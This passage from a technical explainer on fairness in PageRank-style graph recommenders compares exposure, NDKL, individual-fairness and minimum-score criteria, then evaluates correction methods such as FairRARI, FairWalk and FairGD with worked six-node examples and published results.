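The theorems also do not determine which criterion to give up. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and the choice depends on what harm an error does and to whom. A false positive from COMPAS can lead to a defendant's detention. A false positive from a recommender mostly wastes the viewer's time, while a false negative means that the overlooked person misses an invitation. This is a good reason to prioritize the true positive rate in recommendation.

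### Exposure

A list can include every relevant node and still disadvantage one group by ranking its nodes low. If the perfect recommender puts its 10 protected nodes in places 41 to 50, the true positive rate is 100% for both groups, but few users scroll far enough to see the protected nodes.

Exposure criteria give each place in the list a weight for the attention it attracts. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, use a common choice, in which place k receives

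1 / log₂(k + 1).

The top place has an exposure of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.29. By this measure, the 10 protected nodes at the bottom of the list get on average 65% as much exposure as the other nodes.

In the six-node example, leaving out the seed, the order is node 3, node 2, node 4 and then nodes 5 and 6. The same ranking gives three quite different ratios:

| What is compared | Protected average | Others' average | Ratio |
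|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the top two | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Score | 0.081 | 0.226 | 36% |
| Exposure over all five places | 0.439 | 0.815 | 54% |

The top-two figure is the right measure for a panel that shows two suggestions, and the score ratio is the right measure for a system that uses the scores as quantities. Exposure suits a list that people read from the top, stopping at different points.

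Krasanakis and Papadopoulos set ranking criteria aside because scores carry finer information than positions. But most recommenders show people a list, so users never see that finer information.

The logarithmic weight has a serious weakness on large networks because it falls so slowly that place 1,000 still has a tenth of the weight of the top place. If a filter ranked all 7,115 protected Twitter users below everyone else, their average exposure over the full ranking would still be about 85% of the others', so complete segregation would pass an 80% test. Giving no weight to places that people never see fixes this. If a page shows only the top ten users, the protected users' exposure is zero.

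The shape of the curve also matters on short lists. With a weight of 1/k, the six-node ratio is 35% instead of 54%. An analyst with click records should estimate the curve from them, after allowing for better suggestions tending to appear higher in the list.

Two measures of exposure can favour different systems even when neither uses position weights. In Di Palma and colleagues' audit of menswear recommendations, methods that weight all neighbours equally spread recommendations more evenly over the products (0.51 against 0.32 on an index where higher means more even), but methods that weight neighbours differently put more of the less popular products into the average list (38% against 34%).

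### Exposure in proportion to merit

Equal exposure shares the pRule's fault of ignoring relevance. A common refinement divides each group's total exposure by its merit, for example its number of relevant nodes, and requires the ratios to be equal across groups.

In the six-node example, with nodes 2 and 4 as the hidden members, each group has one relevant candidate. The protected group has a total exposure of 1.318 and the others 1.631, a ratio of 81%. The ratio in the table above was lower, at 54%, mainly because that calculation averages the protected group's exposure over three nodes, two of which are irrelevant.

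However, a group can receive its fair share of exposure through irrelevant members. Of the protected group's exposure of 1.318, only 0.5 goes to node 4, and the rest goes to two nodes outside the community. Counting only the exposure of relevant nodes avoids this problem and gives a ratio of 0.5 to 0.631, or 79%. This version amounts to equal opportunity weighted by position, so it also depends on unbiased labels.

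### Exposure of pairs

A friend recommender ranks pairs of people. Researchers in link prediction usually test whether pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups have similar average scores. Mattos and colleagues show that this test combines pairs of men with pairs of women, so a system can pass even if it suggests men to each other but never suggests women to each other. They also show that it doesn't account for the order in which pairs are ranked.

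Suppose that 50% of the existing links on a network join two men, 30% join two women and 20% join a man and a woman. A list of ten suggestions has the same proportions, but the two man-woman pairs are ranked ninth and tenth, so they receive 13% of the exposure instead of 20%. If all ten scores are about equal, the list still passes the usual test.

Mattos and colleagues recommend a measure called normalised discounted KL-divergence (NDKL), which checks the mix at every point in the list:

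NDKL = (1/Z) × Σ D(mix of the first k places, target mix) / log₂(k + 1), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/t) over all types, where p is a type's share so far and t is its target. It is zero when the mix matches the target. Z is the sum of the position weights. A ranking that matched the target at every position would score zero, but short lists cannot do this because the first position holds only one individual, so the mix there is all one type. When the measure is applied to single nodes in the six-node example, with a target of 60% protected, the actual ranking scores 0.53 and the best possible order scores 0.18.

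Oldenburg and colleagues repeated the work on six datasets. They found errors in the original code, which had computed the target mix from individual nodes instead of pairs. The main finding still held after the code was corrected. As exposure shifted between the two kinds of same-group pair, the result of the usual test barely changed, while NDKL changed a lot.

The weak part of this approach is the target, which Mattos and colleagues take from the existing links. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that a good result then shows only that the recommender has not amplified the existing pattern. In the six-node network, one link in seven joins the two groups, so a recommender could score well by making one suggestion in seven across the groups indefinitely, whatever the reason they were originally separated.

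### Similar nodes, similar scores

Group criteria can all be satisfied while two people in almost the same position receive very different treatment. Individual fairness addresses this directly. Hardt and colleagues trace it to Dwork and colleagues, who argued in 2012 that similar individuals should face similar chances of each outcome. For scores on a graph, one can write the condition as

|r[u] − r[v]| ≤ L × d(u, v) for every pair of nodes u and v,

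where d measures how different two nodes are and L is the largest gap allowed per unit of difference.

A graph filter automatically satisfies a minimal version of individual fairness, because nodes in identical positions relative to the seed, such as nodes 5 and 6, get identical scores. A correction that uses group labels can violate this criterion. In the earlier example of a node between two communities, the node scored 0.061 with one label and 0.233 with the other, although its links were the same.

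Beyond such exact matches, the assessment depends on d, and Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable measure can be hard to find. Nodes 3 and 4, for example, each have three links and are mirror images of each other, but node 3 scores 0.250 and node 4 scores 0.122.

- If d is the number of hops between two nodes, they are one unit apart. Their gap of 0.128 is the largest across any link in the network, so a strict L would flag it.
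- If d compares roles in the network without regard to the seed, they are the same, and any gap is unfair.
- If d compares distances from the seed, they differ, because node 3 is one hop away and node 4 is two. The gap may be fine.

The last choice is close to what a personalised filter exists to do. The role-based choice would forbid personalisation altogether.

Measuring difference by links also adds less than it seems to, because PageRank already reduces the differences between linked nodes' scores, after allowing for how many links each node has. Kariotakis and Konar show that PageRank scores solve a minimisation problem with two terms, one that pulls linked nodes towards similar scores and one that keeps the scores near the priors. On a network with two-way links, the first term is proportional to the sum of (r[u]/d_u − r[v]/d_v)² over all links, where d_u is node u's degree. A larger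 a makes PageRank reduce these differences more strongly.

The same choice of d makes the criterion nearly insensitive to homophily. On the Twitter network, links between the two sides are rare, so most users on one side are many hops from most users on the other. The criterion therefore permits large differences between them, and a filter with a pRule of 13% could pass.

### A minimum score

Kariotakis and Konar propose a criterion that needs no measure of similarity. It sets a floor α_k for the scores of chosen nodes in each group k. They take the motivation from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. Because the scores sum to 1, the floors must satisfy

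Σ α_k × (number of chosen nodes in group k) ≤ 1.

In the six-node example, a floor of 0.1 for every node uses 0.6 of the total score and leaves 0.4 for the filter to distribute. A floor of 1/6 would make all the scores equal.

A floor is needed because group targets can push individual scores to zero. When the correction used a 90% target, 37 of the 49 political books on the other side ended with a score of zero, while 12 shared the remaining 10%. Kariotakis and Konar show that this happens because the correction minimizes the total squared change in scores, which means adding the same amount to every node on one side and subtracting the same amount from every node on the other. A node whose score is smaller than the subtraction stops at zero. The correction then takes the shortfall from the remaining nodes, which increases the subtraction and brings more of them to zero.

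The same thing happens in the six-node example with a 90% target for nodes 4, 5 and 6, which gain 0.219 each. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 would have to lose 0.219 each, but node 2 has only 0.201, so it drops to zero and nodes 1 and 3 lose 0.228 each.

| Node | Original score | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (seed) | 0.306 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.201 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.122 | 0.341 |
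| 5 and 6 | 0.060 each | 0.279 each |

The group total is exactly on target, yet node 2, a direct neighbour of the seed, ends with a score of zero, while nodes 5 and 6, three hops away, are among the top three. A score of zero is worse than a low one because it can remove a node from every later step, including sampling, where even a small score would give it some chance of being selected.

Combining a floor with a group target prevents zero scores, but the floor has to fit within the group's share. If 49 books share 10% of the score, no common floor can exceed 0.002, about a fifth of the average score in that network. A floor also doesn't address rank. Raising nodes 5 and 6 from 0.060 to 0.08 leaves them at the bottom of the original list.

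The experiments on the combined criterion show that the method can enforce a floor, but they do not test its Rawlsian purpose. Kariotakis and Konar applied the floor to the best-connected 1% of one group and set it so that those nodes would together hold at least a quarter of the total score. They set no floor for the nodes with the fewest links, which a floor is supposed to protect.

### What each criterion requires and misses

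| Criterion | What an analyst needs to know | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score parity (pRule, φ-fairness) | Scores and groups | A gap in average scores | Relevance, list order, and nodes with nothing in a group that is on target |
| Universal personalised fairness | Links and groups | Users whose scores favour one side | Relevance and list order |
| Equal opportunity | Recommendations, groups and true members | Relevant nodes that the filter finds less often in one group | Biased labels and order within the list; has no value if no protected node is relevant |
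| Equalised odds | The same | Also unequal rates of wrong recommendations | The same, and unequal precision |
| Equal precision (predictive parity) | The same | Recommendations that are less reliable for one group | Relevant nodes that never appear |
| Equal exposure | Ranking, groups and how attention falls with position | A group low in the list | Relevance, and almost everything on a long list without a cut-off |
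| Exposure in proportion to merit | The same, and true members | Relevant groups placed too low | Biased labels, and exposure that goes to the wrong members |
| NDKL | Ranking, group pairs and a target mix | A skewed mix near the top | Bias in the target itself |
| Individual fairness | A measure of how different two nodes are | Unequal scores for similar nodes | Gaps between groups that the measure treats as different |
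| Minimum score | Scores and a chosen floor | Nodes with little or no score | Relevance, rank and any gap above the floor |

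## What happens to recommendations when a criterion is enforced

Most correction methods enforce score parity, which requires only scores and group labels. They change the scores, seeds, links or hop weights, and two methods that reach the same parity can recommend different people. In the six-node example, with node 1 as the seed and a = 0.85, the protected nodes 4, 5 and 6 hold 24% of the score. In most of the worked examples below, the target share is 50%, which is a pRule of 100%.

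### Changing the scores

Group-wise rescaling multiplies each group's scores by its own constant. To give the protected group a share φ, its constant is φ divided by its current share, and the constant for everyone else is (1 − φ) divided by their current share. Here the constants are 2.06 for the protected group and 0.66 for everyone else. The order within each group stays the same.

Projection onto the fair set meets the target with the smallest total squared change to the scores. The earlier example used this correction with a 90% target. With a 50% target, it adds 0.086 to each protected score and subtracts 0.086 from each of the others.

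FairRARI, the algorithm of Kariotakis and Konar, makes this correction during the calculation instead of at the end:

1. Run one round of PageRank, replacing r with aWr + (1 − a)q.
2. Project the result onto the fair set.
3. Repeat both steps until the scores stop changing.

Each correction spreads along the links in later rounds, so the final adjustment differs from node to node. In the AUC column below, nodes 2 and 4 are again the hidden members.

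| Method | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Nodes 5 and 6 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.201 | 0.250 | 0.122 | 0.060 | 67% |
| Rescaling | 0.133 | 0.165 | 0.252 | 0.124 | 83% |
| Projection | 0.115 | 0.164 | 0.208 | 0.146 | 50% |
| FairRARI | 0.113 | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.149 | 50% |

All three corrections put node 4 at the top of the list. Projection and FairRARI also put node 2, a direct neighbour of the seed, at the bottom, because adding equal amounts to scores helps the lowest scorers most. FairRARI barely differs from a single projection here. It produced no zeros on the political books, but with a 90% target it also gives node 2 a score of zero, so it does not always avoid them.

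The mathematical guarantees for FairRARI are weaker than the paper states. Kariotakis and Konar present a proof that, on networks with two-way links, the final scores minimise PageRank's objective subject to the target. One step assumes that increasing the magnitude of every term in a sum increases the sum, which is false when some terms are negative. In the six-node example, FairRARI gives node 4 a score of 0.203, but its score at the true minimum is 0.208. The convergence proof assumes that a hop never increases the distance between two lists of scores, which can be false on networks with several hubs.

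### The tests of FairRARI

Kariotakis and Konar tested FairRARI on 22 datasets covering 15 networks, some of which appear twice with different groups. The networks include streamers on Twitch, developers on GitHub and users of the music service Deezer. Every node was a seed, so the tests do not show what happens to one user's recommendations.

FairRARI met its targets, including those for four groups at once, and stayed closer to the original scores than the jump-vector and locally fair methods described below. The main measure of closeness was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in score. When the target equalled a group's original share, FairRARI left the scores unchanged, while the earlier methods typically had a total variation of about 0.5. FairRARI took at most 10% longer than ordinary PageRank. Some earlier methods took over 50 times as long, but they were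 written in a different programming language, which may explain part of the gap.

These results are less impressive than they look, because group-wise rescaling, which the tests did not include, would do at least as well on total variation. Moving a group from 24% to 50% of the score requires a total variation of at least 0.26, and any method that only raises one group's scores and only lowers the other's achieves that minimum. Rescaling always changes scores this way, and it never turns a positive score into zero. In the six-node example, all three corrections have the same total variation, although their AUCs range from 50% to 83%.

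On every dataset except the political blogs, each group's original share was also within two percentage points of its share of the nodes. Most of the tests therefore measured how well a method moves a network away from parity. FairRARI's advantage is that it can combine group targets with minimum scores, which simple rescaling cannot do.

### Changing the seeds

PageRank's jump vector lists how often the walker restarts at each node. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues keep the links unchanged and choose a new jump vector that meets the target with the smallest squared change in the scores. This is a convex problem, so standard software can find the best vector.

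As the network of hubs and followers showed, no jump vector can give the protected group a larger share than the best single seed for that group, or a smaller share than the worst. In the six-node example, the group's share can range from 24% to 76%. Finding this range takes about as much computation as one run of PageRank. The method adds two nodes that the walker can never leave, one for each group. At every step, the walker moves with probability 1 − a to the added node for the group it is in. The chance of ending at the protected group's node equals that group's share. Finding the best jump vector is slower because it requires the full scores from every possible seed.

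With the best jump vector for a 50% share in the six-node example, the walk restarts about 48% of the time at node 1, 13% at node 4, and 20% at each of nodes 5 and 6. The AUC is again 50%.

Wang and colleagues argue that changing the jump vector in a personalised recommender makes little sense, because the vector represents the user's interests. This objection is strong when the vector comes from a viewing history, since the new vector would include films the user never watched. It is weaker for a community with few known members, because the members used as seeds are only a sample of the community.

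### Editing priors with a few parameters

Krasanakis and colleagues also change the priors, but they use a formula with five adjustable numbers instead of choosing each prior separately. They run the filter once and compute each node's error, e, which is the absolute difference between its prior and its score divided by the highest score. The new prior is

k × (old prior) + c × e^(−b·e) + (1 − c) × e^(b·e),

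where the e raised to a power is the usual mathematical constant. The numbers b and c take one value for protected nodes and another for everyone else, while k is shared and controls how much of the old prior survives. The filter then spreads the new priors as usual.

The six-node example can use k = 0 and c = 1 for all nodes, with b = 4.2 for protected nodes and 10 for the others. The new priors are then 1 for the seed, 0.19 for node 4, 0.44 for nodes 5 and 6, and almost zero for nodes 2 and 3. These priors give a pRule of 100% and are close to the best jump vector. Other values of the five numbers would also reach parity.

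A search procedure chooses the numbers by trying five values of one number, keeping the best, halving the range for that number and moving to the next. Each trial runs the filter once, which took one or two seconds on the largest networks. The objective combines the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original scores with a reward for a higher pRule. One version of the objective aims for full parity, while the other gives the pRule ten times the weight but stops rewarding increases above 80%.

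A convergence result explains why a rough formula for editing the priors might be enough. The gradient of the objective is the direction of change in the scores that worsens it fastest. Suppose an edit moves the priors in the opposite direction, with some error. The filter shrinks some patterns more than others, so it could shrink the useful part of the edit and preserve the error. With symmetric normalisation, PageRank multiplies every pattern by a factor between (1 − a)/(1 + a) and 1. If the error is smaller in magnitude than (1 − a)/(1 + a) times the gradient, the useful part still outweighs it, and each small edit improves the objective.

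The limit on the relative error is 0.081 at a = 0.85 and 0.005 at a = 0.99. Krasanakis and colleagues call such limits lax because the average node's score on a large network is far smaller, but a relative error can't be compared with a node's score. To keep the relative error within 0.081, the edit must point within about five degrees of the ideal direction. Five numbers may not be enough to achieve that on a network with thousands of nodes. The researchers acknowledge that only experiments can show whether the formula works.

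The theorem also needs a smooth objective, but the pRule has a sharp corner at exact parity, where the lower and higher groups swap. The theorem's published version covers post-processing such as the sweep ratio, but one inequality in its proof can fail when post-processing multiplies nodes by different factors.

### Changing the links

Locally fair PageRank makes every node pass the fraction φ of its outgoing score to protected nodes, which is the only way to achieve universal personalised fairness. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues propose a neighbourhood version and a residual version. They illustrate the residual version with a node that has one protected and four unprotected neighbours, and a target of φ = 0.5.

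In the neighbourhood version, the protected neighbour receives half of the node's outgoing score and each of the others receives an eighth. In the residual version, every neighbour receives an eighth, and the remaining three eighths go to protected nodes anywhere in the network, so the protected group still gets half in total. The network's owner can divide this remainder equally, in proportion to the original PageRank, or by searching for the division that changes the scores least. The search can stop at a local optimum, and it runs a few hundred rounds of a few hundred trials each, so it can take tens of thousands of runs of PageRank.

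When a node has only one protected neighbour, the neighbourhood version greatly favours that neighbour. The residual version sends score to nodes that aren't neighbours, and both versions do so when a node has no protected neighbours.

FairWalk, a method from 2019, follows the neighbourhood version but never adds links. A node with neighbours in both groups divides its score equally between the groups, and a node with neighbours in only one group divides its score as before. In the six-node network, only nodes 3 and 4 have neighbours in both groups, so FairWalk changes only how those two divide their scores, and the pRule rises from 32% to just 39%. When homophily is strong, most nodes have neighbours in only one group, so FairWalk has the least effect in networks where the groups are most separated.

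FairWalk can also overshoot when the protected group is tiny. On the DBLP co-author network in the twelve-network experiment, it lowered the pRule from 75% to 9%. The protected group had only 193 authors, and an author with even one protected co-author would pass half of their score to that group, so the protected authors probably ended up with far too much of the score.

### Reweighting existing links

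Wang and colleagues' method, FairGD, adjusts the weights of all existing links together. It compares each group's share of PageRank with its target, then estimates each link's influence on that share by multiplying the score of the link's starting node by the amount that its endpoint eventually passes to the group. It strengthens links that lead towards groups below their targets and weakens the others, then adjusts each node's weights so that they are non-negative and sum to 1. It repeats these steps until the fairness loss stops falling.

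Keeping the links fixed limits the shares that any weights can produce. If a group receives a fraction s of the restarts, its share of the total score must lie between

(1 − a)s and a + (1 − a)s.

The lower limit on a group's share of the score is the share that restarts deliver directly to the group. The upper limit is all of the score except what restarts deliver directly to nodes outside the group. With every node as a seed and a = 0.85, a group with 25% of the nodes can receive between 3.75% and 88.75% of the score. With these settings, a group with less than a third of the nodes cannot reach a 90% target.

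The limit is tighter for a single seed outside the protected group. If the nearest protected node is d hops from the seed, the group can receive at most a^d of the score. For node 1 in the six-node network, which is two hops away, the limit is 0.85², or 72%. If no path leads from the seed to the group, the group's share is zero whatever the weights are.

Wang and colleagues claim that very small changes to the weights greatly improve fairness. On five networks, FairGD generally came at least as close to the targets as earlier methods, usually with smaller changes to the weights. The changes grew as the target moved further from the original share.

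The limited versions allow larger changes than their name suggests. The strictest lets each weight change by 10% of its value plus 0.1. A user with 20 friends gives each one a weight of 0.05, so any of those weights can drop to zero or triple. Even so, on the news article network, the limited versions missed targets above 50%. At a 50% target, they also disturbed the order within groups more than the version without limits, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for the strictest version against 0.97 without limits.

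Kariotakis and Konar reached a much less favourable conclusion. They left FairGD, FairWalk and two related methods out of their main comparison because all four missed the target shares by a wide margin. Some misses were unavoidable. For example, one group, authors who first published in 2016 or later, makes up 8% of its network and could not reach a 90% share by reweighting.

That does not fully explain the disagreement. Both papers used a = 0.85, treated every node as a seed and tested the Twitter network. Wang and colleagues found that FairGD came closer to the targets on that network than FairWalk did. Kariotakis and Konar report that all four methods missed the targets by the same amount on every network except the political blogs. Four different algorithms would be unlikely to do that, especially as FairGD directly minimises that amount. The later tests may have been faulty, and rerunning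 both sets of code on the Twitter network would help to settle this.

### Adding links

Adding links can bring groups closer to parity than any reweighting of the existing links. In the six-node network, the friendship between nodes 1 and 6 raised the pRule to 60% with node 1 as the seed. A second friendship, between nodes 2 and 5, gives every node exactly one friend in the other triangle. The pRule is then 65% whichever node is the seed, so even this well-mixed network fails the 80% test at a = 0.85.

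A platform can only suggest friendships, and Wang and colleagues point out that planners must allow for people declining them. This makes a fixed target hard to guarantee. But unlike the other corrections, an accepted link changes who knows whom, which may matter more than changing the scores if exclusion caused the gap.

### Changing the filter itself

In spectral design, the designer chooses the hop weights by how they affect each pattern of values in the network. A pattern with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by h_0 + h_1λ + h_2λ² + …, so the designer can pick weights that shrink the patterns separating the two groups. Raising the parameter *a* also shrinks these patterns, but less precisely.

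The six-node example shows the limit of this approach. With node 1 as the seed, two patterns carry the difference between the triangles, with eigenvalues of 0.80 and −0.63. After n hops, the protected share minus the other share is

−1.14 × 0.80ⁿ + 0.14 × (−0.63)ⁿ,

which is negative for every n. No set of positive hop weights can therefore bring the protected group up to 50%, although very long walks come close. Negative weights can do it, but they subtract score from the nodes nearest the seed. The patterns that separate the groups are largely the same ones that show who is close to the seed, so removing them also removes the personalisation.

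In 2023, Krasanakis and Papadopoulos replaced the five-number formula with a neural network, which can represent far more kinds of edit. The network takes each node's original prior, original score and group, and produces a new prior for the filter to spread. Together, the network and the filter act as a surrogate for the original filter. They train the network to keep the new scores close to the original ones while meeting a parity constraint. In their tests with eight filters, the method met parity constraints and preserved AUC at least as well as the alternatives. However, it has to train the network afresh for each set of seeds, which could be too slow for a service with millions of users.

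### Results on twelve networks

Krasanakis and colleagues ran the broadest comparison that starts from community members, using twelve networks. The averages below cover four filters on each network, without the sweep ratio, and count only held-out nodes.

| Correction | AUC | pRule | Results with a pRule of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 52% | 21% |
| FairWalk | 75% | 47% | 17% |
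| Group-wise rescaling | 73% | 68% | 33% |
| Moving score directly between groups | 67% | 83% | 75% |
| Prior editing, full parity | 69% | 92% | 88% |
| Prior editing, 80% target | 72% | 86% | 90% |

The paper calls the direct-transfer method LFPRO, which is also the name of the locally fair method that searches for the best way to divide the remainder. But the procedure the paper describes moves finished scores between groups and does not change the links, so its result is not good evidence about locally fair PageRank.

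Prior editing with an 80% target offers the best compromise in the table, with a higher average AUC than direct transfer and a slightly higher pRule. FairWalk's average pRule is below that of the unmodified filters only because of DBLP. On the other eleven networks, both average about 50%.

The averages hide large differences between networks. These are the results of prior editing with an 80% target for PageRank at a = 0.85:

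| Network | AUC before | AUC after | pRule before | pRule after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 71% | 74% | 48% | 92% |
| Squirrel | 64% | 75% | 36% | 83% |
| Citeseer | 84% | 82% | 13% | 82% |
| Amazon | 81% | 72% | 1% | 83% |
| PubMed | 90% | 79% | 45% | 86% |
| Maven | 100% | 86% | 50% | 91% |
| DBLP | 92% | 89% | 75% | 66% |

No method was best on every dataset. Correction improved both measures on ACM and Squirrel, possibly because the edited priors gave some weight to community members that the seeds barely reached. It reduced both on DBLP, where Krasanakis and colleagues suspect that the formula needs more terms. Rescaling and direct transfer were better choices on Maven, since both kept the AUC at 100% and reached pRules of 83% and 84%.

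Aiming for full parity could also produce less parity than aiming for 80%. On Citeseer, the full-parity version reached a pRule of only 43% at a = 0.85. Its objective gives parity a tenth of the weight, so keeping scores closer to the original outweighed the low pRule.

With the sweep ratio, the 80% version of prior editing appears to lose almost no accuracy, with an average AUC of 76% and a pRule of 88%, compared with an AUC of 77% for unmodified filters. But more than half of the sweep ratio's improvement in AUC comes from the Twitter network, where the AUC rises to 100% for all four filters while the pRule stays between 80% and 88%. As in the earlier Twitter results, scores that separate the two sides this well can pass the 80% test even when a short list contains almost no protected users.

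### Closeness to the original scores

Nearly all of these methods try to keep the new scores close to the original ones. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues define "utility loss" as the squared distance from the original PageRank scores, which assumes that those scores are useful. This is reasonable if the links are good evidence of relevance, but if the scores are biased, a small distance means only that the correction kept as much of the bias as the target allowed.

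Suppose nodes 1 and 6 would have been friends if exclusion had not kept the groups apart. With that friendship in the network, node 6 would score 0.159, ahead of node 4 at 0.132 and node 5 at 0.082. Without it, nodes 5 and 6 occupy identical positions, so rescaling, projection, FairRARI, the best jump vector and prior editing all give them the same score. These methods can restore the group's total but cannot identify node 6 as the person who lost out.

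Testing recommendations against real community members is better than testing them against the original ranking, because it does not assume that ranking is correct. The twelve-network experiment has this advantage over the tests of FairRARI and FairGD. But membership records can reflect the same exclusion as the links. A stronger test would show the original and corrected recommendations to randomly chosen users, including users who previously had little contact with the protected group, and compare which ones they found useful.

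### The need for group labels

These methods need every node's group label to enforce parity across a whole network. Krasanakis and colleagues gave their algorithms the labels of both the training nodes and the held-out nodes, and withheld only which nodes would be used for testing. A real platform may not have a complete set of group labels, and using them can create legal problems.

Researchers often guess missing group labels. For a network of mathematicians around Paul Erdős, Kariotakis and Konar used ChatGPT to infer gender from names. Errors in such labels make the correction less effective, but a pRule computed from the same labels doesn't reveal this. For example, two groups of equal size might have a pRule of 32%, with 10% of the labels in each group wrong regardless of score. Rescaling by these labels raises the reported pRule to 100%, but raises the pRule between the true groups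 to only 63%.
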